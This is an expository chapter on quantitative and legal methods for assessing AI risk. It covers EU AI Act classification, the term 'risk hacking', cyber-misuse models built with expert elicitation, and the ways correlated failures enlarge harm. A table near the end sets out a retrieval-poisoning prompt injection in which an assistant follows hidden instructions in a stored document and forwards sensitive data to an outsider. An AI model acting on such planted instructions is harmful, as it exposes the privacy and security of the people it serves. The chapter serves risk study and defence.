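In 2025, Novelli and Rotolo, who helped develop the 2024 method, proposed another version with Ferrigno and other colleagues. It keeps the reoffending example and the rules for likelihood and severity, but leaves out the grid and the weight formula. The assessor describes specific uses of a system, notes which rights each use promotes or demotes, and ranks the rights by priority for that use instead of giving each right a number.

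One example is software that helps a university award scholarships. If students must consent and the software stores little data, it promotes privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. If it works without consent and awards money by family income, it promotes social assistance and demotes privacy. If it works without consent and considers only academic results, it promotes merit and demotes privacy. The university can see what it gains and gives up with each design, which a single risk category would not show.

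The order of priority allows exceptions. In another example, developers train an AI system on patients' records without consent during a deadly pandemic. Privacy ranks above public health, but this use already demotes privacy, so the assessor follows the right to public health instead. The assessor can also revise conclusions. If new evidence shows that a facial recognition system discriminates against a minority, the assessor can withdraw an earlier judgement that its benefits to public safety justified its use. The weight formula could also take the new evidence into account, but only if someone recalculated it.

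In the last step of the method, Ferrigno and colleagues compare designs by giving each right a score of *y/x*, where *y* is the number of rights in the ranking and *x* is the right's position. For each design, they add the scores of the rights that the assessor follows and subtract the scores of the rights that the use demotes. The design with the highest total has the lowest legal risk.

In the pandemic example, public health ranks second of two and scores 2/2 = 1, while privacy ranks first and scores 2/1 = 2. The total is 1 − 2 = −1. A version that waits for patients' consent follows privacy and scores 2, or 1 if the assessor thinks the delay demotes public health. A developer seeking the lowest legal risk would therefore leave out the pandemic use, even though the ranking had justified it. The assessor could reduce this conflict by ranking public health first during a pandemic, which the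 method allows because priorities can differ between uses.

The scores have some odd properties. The highest-ranked right counts 2 in a list of two but 5 in a list of five, so if privacy ranks first, adding three minor rights below it makes a violation of privacy look worse. The highest-ranked right always counts exactly twice as much as the second, whatever the two rights are. The objection that rights have no common unit also applies to these scores.

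The total also leaves out likelihood. The model records only whether a use demotes privacy, so one leaked file counts the same as a million, and a use that happens once a decade counts the same as one that happens every day. Ferrigno and colleagues describe risk in terms of likelihood and severity earlier in the chapter, but don't connect either to the score. They present the work as a conceptual framework and leave a full formal model and algorithms for later.

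### Who would do the calculation?

Novelli and colleagues propose three uses for their method, one of which is for regulators to apply it to the whole Act, classifying scenarios instead of fields. The Commission or its AI Office would set the key drivers, the neighbouring risks and the general importance of each principle, and national authorities would assess individual cases. Novelli and colleagues consider this the least feasible use, because legislators modelled the Act on product-safety law, which relies on fixed lists. Different countries might also classify the same software differently. Novelli and colleagues respond that risk does depend on context, and that the Commission and the Court of Justice could keep national decisions consistent.

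The method could also help companies with their internal risk management, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. The list of determinants and drivers is useful for this even without a grid or formula, because a company that finds a missing safeguard can add it without calculating a risk category.

Companies can also use the model to challenge a classification. Article 6(3) lets them remove an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, but the Act provides no method for calculating that risk. AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative*, inspired by the 2024 article, offers to help organisations reassess their systems' risk levels in this way and perhaps reduce their regulatory burdens. Novelli and colleagues also wanted to let companies challenge bans.

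A company that calculates its own system's risk has an interest in the result. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* uses the term "risk hacking" for choosing methods or measurements that give a system a lower category. Novelli and colleagues' grid would make this easy. The provider of an exam-scoring system could state the likelihood of harm per pupil instead of per year, call an unfair mark "moderate" instead of "serious", and arrive at minimal risk without saying anything false.

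The Act closes this route for reoffending software, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the regulator would need to define the severity levels, the unit of likelihood and the general importance of each principle before companies start calculating. Novelli and colleagues propose that the Commission set the importance of principles and the key drivers, but they don't ask it to define severity or the unit of likelihood, which a company could most easily adjust.

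## How can the layers yield an estimate of harm?

The legal method does not fully explain how it gets from its drivers to its percentages. Engineers who assess reactors and aircraft make this step clearer by breaking an accident into smaller events, estimating each one and calculating the total. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a method that does the same for general-purpose AI.

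AI companies already measure what their models can do, but nobody can read the damage that hackers will cause off a high score on a hacking test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats such scores as inputs to a risk model. Murray and colleagues get from the score to the damage in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
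3. Estimate the baseline, which is the value of each factor in a world without AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, such as scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take at different levels of the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates into a total with a range of uncertainty.

### Fault trees and event trees

The second step uses two older tools. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of both to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

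A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a thief steals a clinic's patient records. The thief has to get into the network, either with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and then copy the files. If the password works 30 per cent of the time and the flaw 20 per cent, and the thief can try both independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. If copying then succeeds half the time, the chance of theft is 22 per cent. Murray and colleagues add a rule for cases where the thief has to choose one way in, for example because a failed attempt would alert the clinic. The chance of getting in is then at most 30 per cent.

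An event tree starts from the first event and works forwards. Suppose intruders get into the clinic's network ten times a year and try to lock its files for ransom. An alarm stops them 60 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the clinic can restore the files from backups 75 per cent of the time. The clinic therefore loses its files once a year on average (10 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1).

### Four factors

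Murray and colleagues describe a scenario by its actor (who attacks), its target (who suffers) and its vector (the type of attack). For cyber attacks alone, their lists give 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence networks, and prefer attacks that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyber attacks and keeps nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

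The basic formula multiplies frequency, probability and damage. For deliberate misuse, the team splits the first term in two, because AI may attract new attackers and may also let existing ones work faster:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, to list the steps an attacker has to complete. They then multiply the chances of completing each step given that the previous one succeeded. They leave out a step if its failure would not stop the attack. They also leave out a step, or set its chance to 100 per cent, if another step already covers its failure, which avoids the double counting that is a problem in the layered model.

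In this invented example, criminal gangs attack small companies for ransom.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 9% | 1.8 | 56% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $28.5 million | 2.85 | |

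Without AI, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 50 times and cause $10 million of damage. With AI, they make 1,440 attempts and succeed about 130 times. The damage nearly triples, even though none of the four factors doubles.

### Splitting the increase

The last column of the table is calculated with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.2, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.1 are about 0.182, 0.182, 0.588 and 0.095. Their sum is 1.048, the natural logarithm of 2.85. The share for the chance of success is therefore 0.588 / 1.048, or 56 per cent.

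Murray and colleagues calculate these shares as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. A factor's contribution in dollars depends on the order in which the factors change. The rise in the chance of success adds $8 million to the $10 million baseline if it comes first, but $12.7 million if it comes after the other three factors have increased the damage to $15.8 million. A Shapley value is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four factors.

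The order no longer matters if the analyst measures the contribution in logarithms. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 9 per cent adds ln 1.8 to the logarithm of the total, whatever the other factors are. All 24 contributions are the same, so their average is ln 1.8. Using logarithms makes little difference in this example, since Shapley values in dollars would give shares of about 18, 18, 55 and 9 per cent.

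A government that wants to compare measures should recalculate the total for each one, because these shares don't show how much harm a measure would prevent. If a security update brought the chance of success back to 5 per cent, the damage would fall to $15.8 million. That would remove 68 per cent of the increase, although the chance of success has a share of only 56 per cent. Repeating the calculation for each factor gives figures that add up to 134 per cent, because some of the increase depends on more than one factor and is counted under each. Deaths attributed to smoking and to asbestos can add up to more than the total for the same reason.

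The shares also don't show the size or direction of the change. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success but halves the number of attempts because the gangs become more selective. The damage stays the same, but the shares are +50 and −50 per cent because the team divides by the sum of the absolute values.

### Factors and determinants

Murray and colleagues define a hazard much as the layered model does, as a capability, property or tendency of an AI model that could cause harm. They don't sort their factors under the four determinants, and the two lists match only roughly.

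| Factor | Nearest determinant | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Hazard | How much victims usually pay, and how often the police catch attackers |
| Attempts per actor | Hazard | How many targets are within reach (exposure) |
| Chance of success | Vulnerability | The AI's capabilities (hazard) and the victims' defences (response) |
| Damage per success | Exposure | Backups (response), and how long a victim can work without its systems (vulnerability) |

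A determinant is a group of causes of one kind, while a factor is a quantity that several kinds of cause can change. For example, the AI's capabilities are a hazard, but they can raise all four factors.

Response fits the four-factor formula worst, because the formula has no separate place for safeguards, whereas an event tree has a branch for each one. The baseline does account for ordinary defences, since past success rates already reflect passwords, alarms and backups. Murray and colleagues don't model how defenders would react to attackers who use AI, arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Jackson and colleagues find the same limitation in most current models, which describe one attack against a fixed level of defence, although the two sides in a real attack may adapt to each other for weeks.

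An analyst can still add a response by changing the factors it affects. If better defences lowered the chance of success with AI from 9 to 6 per cent, the expected harm in the example would fall from $28.5 million to $19 million. Some responses push two factors in opposite directions. A company that pays a ransom quickly may limit its own losses, but easy payments may attract more gangs.

The estimate also leaves out the AI developer's own safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get past the safeguards or because they modify a model whose weights anyone can download. The estimate is therefore closer to intrinsic risk with respect to the AI, but it already includes the effect of the victims' usual defences. The team suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets access. This factor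 should apply only to the increase in harm from AI, because gangs that fail to get access still attack in the old way. If each gang has a 25 per cent chance of access, the estimate becomes $10 million + 0.25 × $18.5 million = $14.6 million. Multiplying the whole $28.5 million by 0.25 would give $7.1 million, which is less than the $10 million of harm the gangs would cause without any AI.

### Estimating the baseline

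Analysts estimate the baseline from past rates of attack, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews each scenario. The data are poor because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, since recent attacks that didn't involve it will be hard to find.

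Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the written reasons for them. For example, they raised the chance that attackers run their own code on a victim's computers from 50 to 85 per cent, and lowered the chance that they collect the victim's data from 90 to 25 per cent. The expert correctly judged whether each false value was too high or too low, and suggested about 60 per cent for the first. This is mildly encouraging, but only one expert took part, and the team had warned that the scenario might contain false values, which an expert without that warning may accept.

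Harm from biological weapons is harder to estimate than harm from cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that there is no comparable database of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, as well as people who can interpret AI test results.

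### The question about the hardest task

Once analysts have a baseline, they need evidence about what AI changes. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, but these are expensive, and each covers only the AI system it tested. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, looking for ones that researchers accept, that are relevant to the scenario and that the best systems are still far from mastering. Jackson and colleagues report growing problems with benchmarks on which systems have reached the top scores, so this last condition has become harder to meet.

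The cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five that cover the range.

For each of these tasks, the experts then imagine an AI system that succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten, can do all the easier tasks, and mostly fails at anything harder. They estimate the value of a factor, such as the chance that a criminal gang could write a certain kind of malware, if attackers had full access to this system. Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to consider what else such a system could probably do beyond the skills the task requires.

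The experts' answers form a scale that converts test results into factor values. If the experts put the chance at 40 per cent for the second task and 60 per cent for the third, a system about halfway between them gets 50 per cent. The team can reuse the scale for new systems without consulting the experts again, and can estimate the effect of systems that don't exist yet. But the scale assumes that every system solves the tasks in the same order. A system that solves the fourth task but fails the second has no clear place on it, so the analysts have to approximate.

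### How the experts answer

Saeri and colleagues rated AI risks with the Delphi method, which, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), established the core principles of structured elicitation. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first studies the scenario and gives estimates with written reasons. The experts then meet to discuss the points on which they disagree most, while people with a strong forecasting record question their reasoning. Afterwards each expert gives a second, private estimate. The experts don't have to agree, and the analysts combine the second estimates.

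For each value, the experts answer four questions in this order:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is the best guess?
- How confident is the expert, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest?

People tend to be overconfident when they give a range, and the protocol is designed to reduce this. An expert who starts with a best guess of 9 per cent may set the limits close to it, at 8 and 10. Thinking first about how low and how high the value could be makes the expert more likely to consider reasons for being wrong. The fourth question lets experts choose their own level of confidence instead of having to give a range for a fixed level, such as 90 per cent.

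A scenario with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 sets of answers from each expert in each round, and Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save time, they skip any step whose chance of success is already above 85 per cent, because AI can't raise it by much. They also try replacing the experts with language models, each given the profile of a particular kind of security expert. This is much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues object that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI is circular, and that the models might give biased answers if they detect the purpose of the question.

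Human experts have limitations too, since few know both AI and the field in which it might do harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use of expert elicitation for the most advanced AI systems as underexplored, even though safety standards recommend the technique where data are sparse.

### From answers to a distribution

The analysts turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how plausible the expert considers each value. For probabilities they fit a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as damage they fit a PERT distribution, a related curve with a minimum *a*, a maximum *b* and a most likely value *m*. Its mean is:

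mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The mean can be well above the best guess. Suppose an expert thinks the most likely damage per attack is $200,000, and the fitted curve runs from $100,000 to $900,000. The mean is (100,000 + 4 × 200,000 + 900,000) / 6 = $300,000, so an analyst who multiplied best guesses would understate the expected harm by a third because of this factor alone.

The analysts combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of the expected harm.

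Taking all the values in a round from the same expert keeps that expert's estimates together. Suppose one expert expects 200 gangs with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, and another expects 100 gangs with a 5 per cent chance. If each gang attacks once, the first expert would expect 20 successful attacks and the second 5, an average of 12.5. Mixing their answers would add two combinations that neither expert believes, each with 10 successes, and lower the average to 11.25.

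The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. Suppose every expert agrees that an attack happens on average once in ten years and costs $1 billion. The simulation then gives $100 million a year with no uncertainty, and so a zero chance of more than $500 million. Yet in about one year out of ten the damage is $1 billion. The phrase "an X per cent chance of more than $Y a year" should therefore refer to the average, unless the analysts also simulate individual attacks.

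Kaplan and Garrick made the same criticism of multiplied scores in 1981. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and recommend modelling such disasters separately. In this example, that would mean estimating the chance of each level of damage in a single year.

### How much detail helps?

Breaking a scenario into smaller steps makes each estimate easier, shows where a defence would do most good, and helps analysts match a step to a benchmark that tests the same skill. But Murray and colleagues warn that more detail can make the result less accurate. An expert who estimates whether state hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If analysts replace that question with five narrower ones about particular methods, they leave out any method they didn't think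 of. The experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrower questions, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

Small errors in the estimate for each step also multiply. If an attack has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Two experts could easily disagree by that much on every step, and their estimates for the whole attack would then differ by a factor of about three.

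Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that current data justify very detailed models. Jackson and colleagues write that detail may give a false sense of accuracy where the evidence is thin. Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and by keeping it whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

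In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that asking experts directly about the final outcome would probably work better than modelling it step by step, especially when the experts know more about a system than its benchmark scores. Someone from the modelling side conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, since experts had complained that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the step they were estimating. The team was working on adding other evidence, such as simulated company networks and incident records.

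The commenter may be right about the accuracy of the total, but a single answer of "$28 million" doesn't show a government whether to spend money on catching gangs or on protecting companies, or show two experts with different totals where they disagree. Analysts could ask for both a direct estimate of the total and the estimates needed to calculate it. A large gap between the direct and calculated totals would be a reason to look for a missing step or a bad estimate.

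### Harms without an attacker or a sequence

Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks. Loss of control has no baseline for comparison because the risk doesn't exist in a world without AI.

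The basic formula also applies when there is no attacker. The health adviser from the earlier example gives about 100 false answers a month, or 1,200 a year. If one in twenty leads a patient to take a wrong dose, the product harms about 60 patients a year.

They make no claim for bias or for harms that spread gradually, such as disruption of the labour market. Suppose companies use AI instead of hiring junior accountants, and ten years later there are too few experienced ones. The damage depends on what thousands of employers, universities and students did in the meantime, and involves no attempted attack or single step that succeeded or failed. The layered model can still list the drivers of such a harm, but it can't put a number on it. Discrimination, which is central to the legal version, is also difficult to express in dollars.

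### Scenarios that nobody listed

Even for cyber attacks, the total covers only the scenarios that the analysts chose. Murray and colleagues admit a bias towards attacks that were common in the past. They defend it for a twelve-month forecast because entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk in that time. That argument is weaker for longer forecasts or if AI progresses faster.

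Some attacks have no usable baseline. Amateur hackers presumably don't sabotage uranium plants at present, so the baseline number of actors is zero. If AI made such attacks possible, the proportional increase would be infinite and the logarithmic shares would be undefined. Murray and colleagues note that analysts would then have to justify absolute numbers instead of estimating how much AI changes an existing crime.

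Analysts can also miss a route within a scenario they did list. Modellers normally allow for this with a "leak" term, a small probability that the attack succeeds in some way nobody described. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the ransom example, a leak of 1 per cent would raise the chance of success with AI from 9 to about 9.9 per cent and the expected harm from $28.5 million to $31.4 million.

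Workshop participants concluded that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues consider such an estimate useful for comparing defences but less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to find some of the missing scenarios. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on records count only the first group. The writer Nassim Taleb called this mistake the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

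In this procedure, an agency, such as a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to the estimates for observed events and publishes both the story and the numbers. It then writes the next story, so each round moves one catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

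The model for this is an exercise in American terrorism insurance. The government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, so that an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered in the affected area. But the exercise dealt mainly with losses. The probability of such an attack is much harder to estimate because none has ever taken place.

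Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst underestimates harm by ignoring imagined events. If underwriters give a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance per year and a cost of $50 billion, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who leaves the catastrophe out underestimates annual harm by that amount, and one who informally accounts for a fifth of it underestimates by $400 million.

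This result assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If the true chance were 0.1 per cent, the expected loss would be $50 million. The underwriters' estimate would then be $450 million too high, while that of the analyst who ignored the catastrophe would be only $50 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues take the danger of overanxious estimates seriously, and argue that a specific story helps to limit them because underwriters can judge whether each event in it is plausible. They recommend keeping the people who write the stories independent of the underwriters.

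However many rounds analysts run, they will miss the events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that the exercise may even make analysts overconfident, since a team that has written many scenarios may underestimate how many it has missed.

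## What happens when drivers depend on each other?

A complete list of scenarios with the right probability for every event can still give the wrong total if the events affect each other. The three kinds of interaction in the climate framework (aggregate, compounding and cascading) change the total by very different amounts.

### The three interactions in numbers

In this invented example, a health service advises patients through a chatbot and a telephone line. Each has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down on the busiest day of the winter, and a breakdown costs $1 million.

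If the two breakdowns are independent and their costs simply add up, the interaction is aggregate. Both happen in 1 per cent of winters (0.1 × 0.1), and the expected loss is $0.20 million. If losing both at once costs $5 million, because patients with urgent symptoms can't reach anyone, the interaction is compounding. The expected loss rises to only $0.23 million, because a double breakdown is still rare. If patients who can't use the chatbot also all ring instead, so that a chatbot failure raises the telephone line's chance of failing to 50 per cent, there is also a cascade, and the expected loss rises to $0.39 million.

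| | Aggregate | Compounding | Compounding and cascading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chatbot fails | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Only the telephone fails | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Both fail | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Cost if both fail | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss | $0.20 million | $0.23 million | $0.39 million |

The cascade without the higher cost would give $0.24 million. Together, the two interactions add $0.19 million, because the cascade makes the expensive outcome five times as likely. An assessor who studied them separately might expect them to add only $0.07 million, since the higher cost alone adds $0.03 million and the cascade alone adds $0.04 million.

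Dependence can also raise the chance of a large loss without changing the expected loss. Suppose that each system still fails in 10 per cent of winters, but half of the chatbot's failures come from power cuts that also stop the telephones. If the costs add up, the expected loss stays at $0.20 million, because the average total cost is the sum of the two average costs whether or not the failures are linked. But the chance of losing $2 million in one winter rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and a health service with $1.5 million in reserve could not cover that loss from its reserve. Cape Town had a similar problem when one drought cut both its water revenue and its tourism.

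### Safeguards that fail together

The health adviser from the earlier example gives about 100 false answers a month. Suppose the company adds a filter, and then a second AI model that reviews whatever the filter lets through. In separate tests, each misses 10 per cent of false answers. If their misses are unrelated, about one false answer a month reaches a patient. If the reviewer misses half of the answers that the filter misses, about five do.

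The separate test results are the same in both cases. On their own, they show only that the joint failure rate is between 0 and 10 per cent. To measure it, the company has to run both safeguards on the same false answers and count how many get past both. In 1,000 such tests, it would expect about 10 if the misses are unrelated and about 50 in the worse case.

Two AI safeguards may well miss the same errors. If the company built both on one language model, or trained them on similar data, a wrong dose that gets past one will probably get past the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to allow for it is to estimate the share of failures with a shared cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 tries. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail once in a million tries. If one failure in ten has a cause that stops both pumps, such as a bad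 batch of lubricant, both fail about once in 10,000 tries. A third pump with the same lubricant would hardly help. Similarly, the health adviser would probably gain more from adding a pharmacist than a third language model, because a pharmacist makes different mistakes.

### Chains, networks and a shared score

Dependence matters just as much for the steps of an attack. Suppose half of all criminal gangs use a strong AI system that gives them a 90 per cent chance of success at each of three steps, and the other half use a weak one that gives them 10 per cent. The average chance at each step is 50 per cent, so treating the steps as independent gives a 12.5 per cent chance of completing all three. But the strong half completes all three 72.9 per cent of the time and the weak half 0.1 per cent, which averages to 36.5 per cent. A gang that has passed the first step probably has the strong system,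 so its chance at the second step is 82 per cent. If it passes that too, its chance at the third is 89 per cent.

The method that Murray and colleagues use allows for this because it bases the chance of success at each step on the AI system's benchmark score and assumes that the previous step succeeded. An analyst who knows the scores in the example can do the calculation separately for each of the two groups and average the results.

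They set out these links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution and arrows show which variables affect it. The arrows lead from the benchmark scores, through the steps of the attack, the number of attackers and the damage, to the total harm. The analyst can enter one score for each benchmark, or spread the probability over several scores if attackers use different AI systems or a system's capability is uncertain. The arrows can't form a loop, so to include defenders and attackers reacting to each other, a modeller would need separate variables for each round.

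A shared score covers only the dependence that comes from the AI system. A company that ignores security updates may also have poor alarms, which makes several steps easier whatever AI the attacker uses. Experts have to account for such causes when they estimate the chance of each step given the one before it. Conditioning on only the previous step works if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones. But attackers may not follow the listed order, and they may repeat a step, such as moving from one computer to another, which is often easier the second time. If the three steps in the example had no fixed order, this method would give 33.6 per cent instead of 36.5 per cent, a small error compared with ignoring dependence.

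For alternative routes, the team uses an OR node, which calculates the chance that at least one route works:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

This formula assumes that the routes are independent, as did the earlier fault tree that put the chance of a break-in at a clinic at 44 per cent. However, a clinic that is careless with passwords is probably also slow to fix its software. If the software flaw works only at clinics where a stolen password also works, the chance of a break-in is the same as for the password alone, 30 per cent. Ignoring a shared weakness therefore leads to overestimating the risk when any one of several routes is enough, and underestimating it when every step in a chain must succeed.

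The network is good for calculating the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another has. A security team that discovers intruders in its backup system couldn't enter that fact and get the chance that they have also copied the customer files. Each step also either succeeds or fails, so the network can't record that intruders got in but left traces that would make them easier to catch later.

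Analysts can also represent dependence without describing its cause. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends Bayesian networks and copulas for this. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one, with a chosen pattern of dependence. An analyst could use one to make damage per attack tend to be higher in years with many attacks. The analyst still has to choose the pattern using data or judgement, and the choice matters most in bad years. With some copulas, two quantities move together in ordinary years but almost never reach their extremes at the same time.

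### Following a hazard through society

The steps in a cyber attack are fairly well known. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, describes a broader method for harms that spread through institutions and markets. Its taxonomy of hazards has four categories: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of risky subjects, what its tools and access allow, and the parts of society or nature it could harm. For each entry, the assessor imagines how far that feature could plausibly develop while the others stay the same, then looks for harms this would make possible.

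The assessor then traces a six-part pathway. The example below is an attack on an AI assistant that looks up information in stored documents.

| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The assistant can add outside documents to its own store |
| Source hazard | An attacker supplies a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant processes and stores the document |
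| Propagation | During a routine task, the assistant retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Terminal hazard | It forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | People's privacy and security |

In the layered model's terms, the first two parts belong to hazard and the last to exposure. The assessor records safeguards with the background facts about the system, so the pathway has no separate place for response.

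One way the method deals with interactions is to have the assessor check whether pairs of features create a risk that neither creates alone. Larger combinations matter too, since logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network may together allow an attack that no two of them would. But the taxonomy's ten groups of features form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the researchers suggest looking for larger combinations in lists of known threats instead of checking them all.

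The second is a list of 26 "propagation operators", ways a harm can spread or grow between steps. "Accrual", for instance, covers unlikely events that become likely over time, as when an attacker keeps trying to get past a filter. "Correlation" covers harms that don't appear in tests of single answers but emerge when many people rely on similar decisions. The list also includes "compounding", but with a narrower meaning than the climate researchers give it. Here it means harm that appears only when something else goes wrong or an unusual combination of circumstances arises.

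To estimate a scenario's probability, the assessor divides it into conditional steps. The simplest version has three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a system can design a certain kind of malware, a 10 per cent chance that someone misuses this ability if it exists, and a 20 per cent chance of serious harm if they do. The probability of the whole scenario is then 1 per cent. An expert asked only how likely misuse is might answer 5 per cent, which already accounts for the chance that the system lacks the ability. Multiplying that answer by 50 per cent would count this chance twice and halve the final estimate.

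*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends rating severity and likelihood in broad bands instead of exact figures. Severity has six bands, from a single death or $10 million in damage to more than 500 million deaths. Likelihood has nine, most covering a tenfold range such as one in 100 to one in ten. No band covers chances between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. Because the bands are so wide, moderate errors from assuming independence may not change the band. The health adviser's estimate falls in the same band whether 1 or 5 per cent of false answers get past both safeguards. For the two pumps, however, assuming independence puts the estimate two bands too low.

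A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the final report gives the highest level in any scenario. The researchers chose the maximum so that mild scenarios wouldn't dilute a serious one. But ten independent scenarios, each with a 5 per cent chance of "severe" harm, together get a 6, the same as one such scenario. The chance that at least one of the ten happens is 40 per cent, which would score 7. Taking the maximum is accurate only if all ten have the same cause and happen together. Readers can partly correct for this because the report shows how many scenarios fall in each cell of the table.

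The researchers make the analysis of interactions optional to save time. Their recommended version for standard assessments includes the check on pairs but leaves out the propagation operators and correlation. When they described the tool, it was an early spreadsheet in initial user testing and their full case studies were still to come, so its accuracy is unproven.

### One model behind many products

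General-purpose AI makes correlation likely because many organisations use the same few models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives the example of a diagnostic system that is biased against a group of patients. If other healthcare providers adopt similar models, patients in that group may get the same wrong diagnosis wherever they go, which makes a second opinion much less useful. Coding assistants could have a similar effect by writing the same security flaw into many companies' software, which one attack could then exploit.

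Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious failure in its diagnostic software. If each uses different software and the failures are unrelated, one hospital a year fails on average, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use one model and every failure comes from that model, the average is the same, but the hospitals all fail together, on average once a century, leaving patients with nowhere else to go.

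Hospitals may still have good reason to use the same software. A developer can test one widely used model more thoroughly than 100 small companies could test theirs, and can correct an error everywhere at once. If sharing a model cut the chance of failure from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the average number of failures would fall tenfold, and hospitals might reasonably accept the small chance of failing together if they kept a way to work without the software. Differences between products also limit the dependence. The homework helper and the health adviser share a model and its false answers, but a teacher and a pharmacist catch different mistakes.

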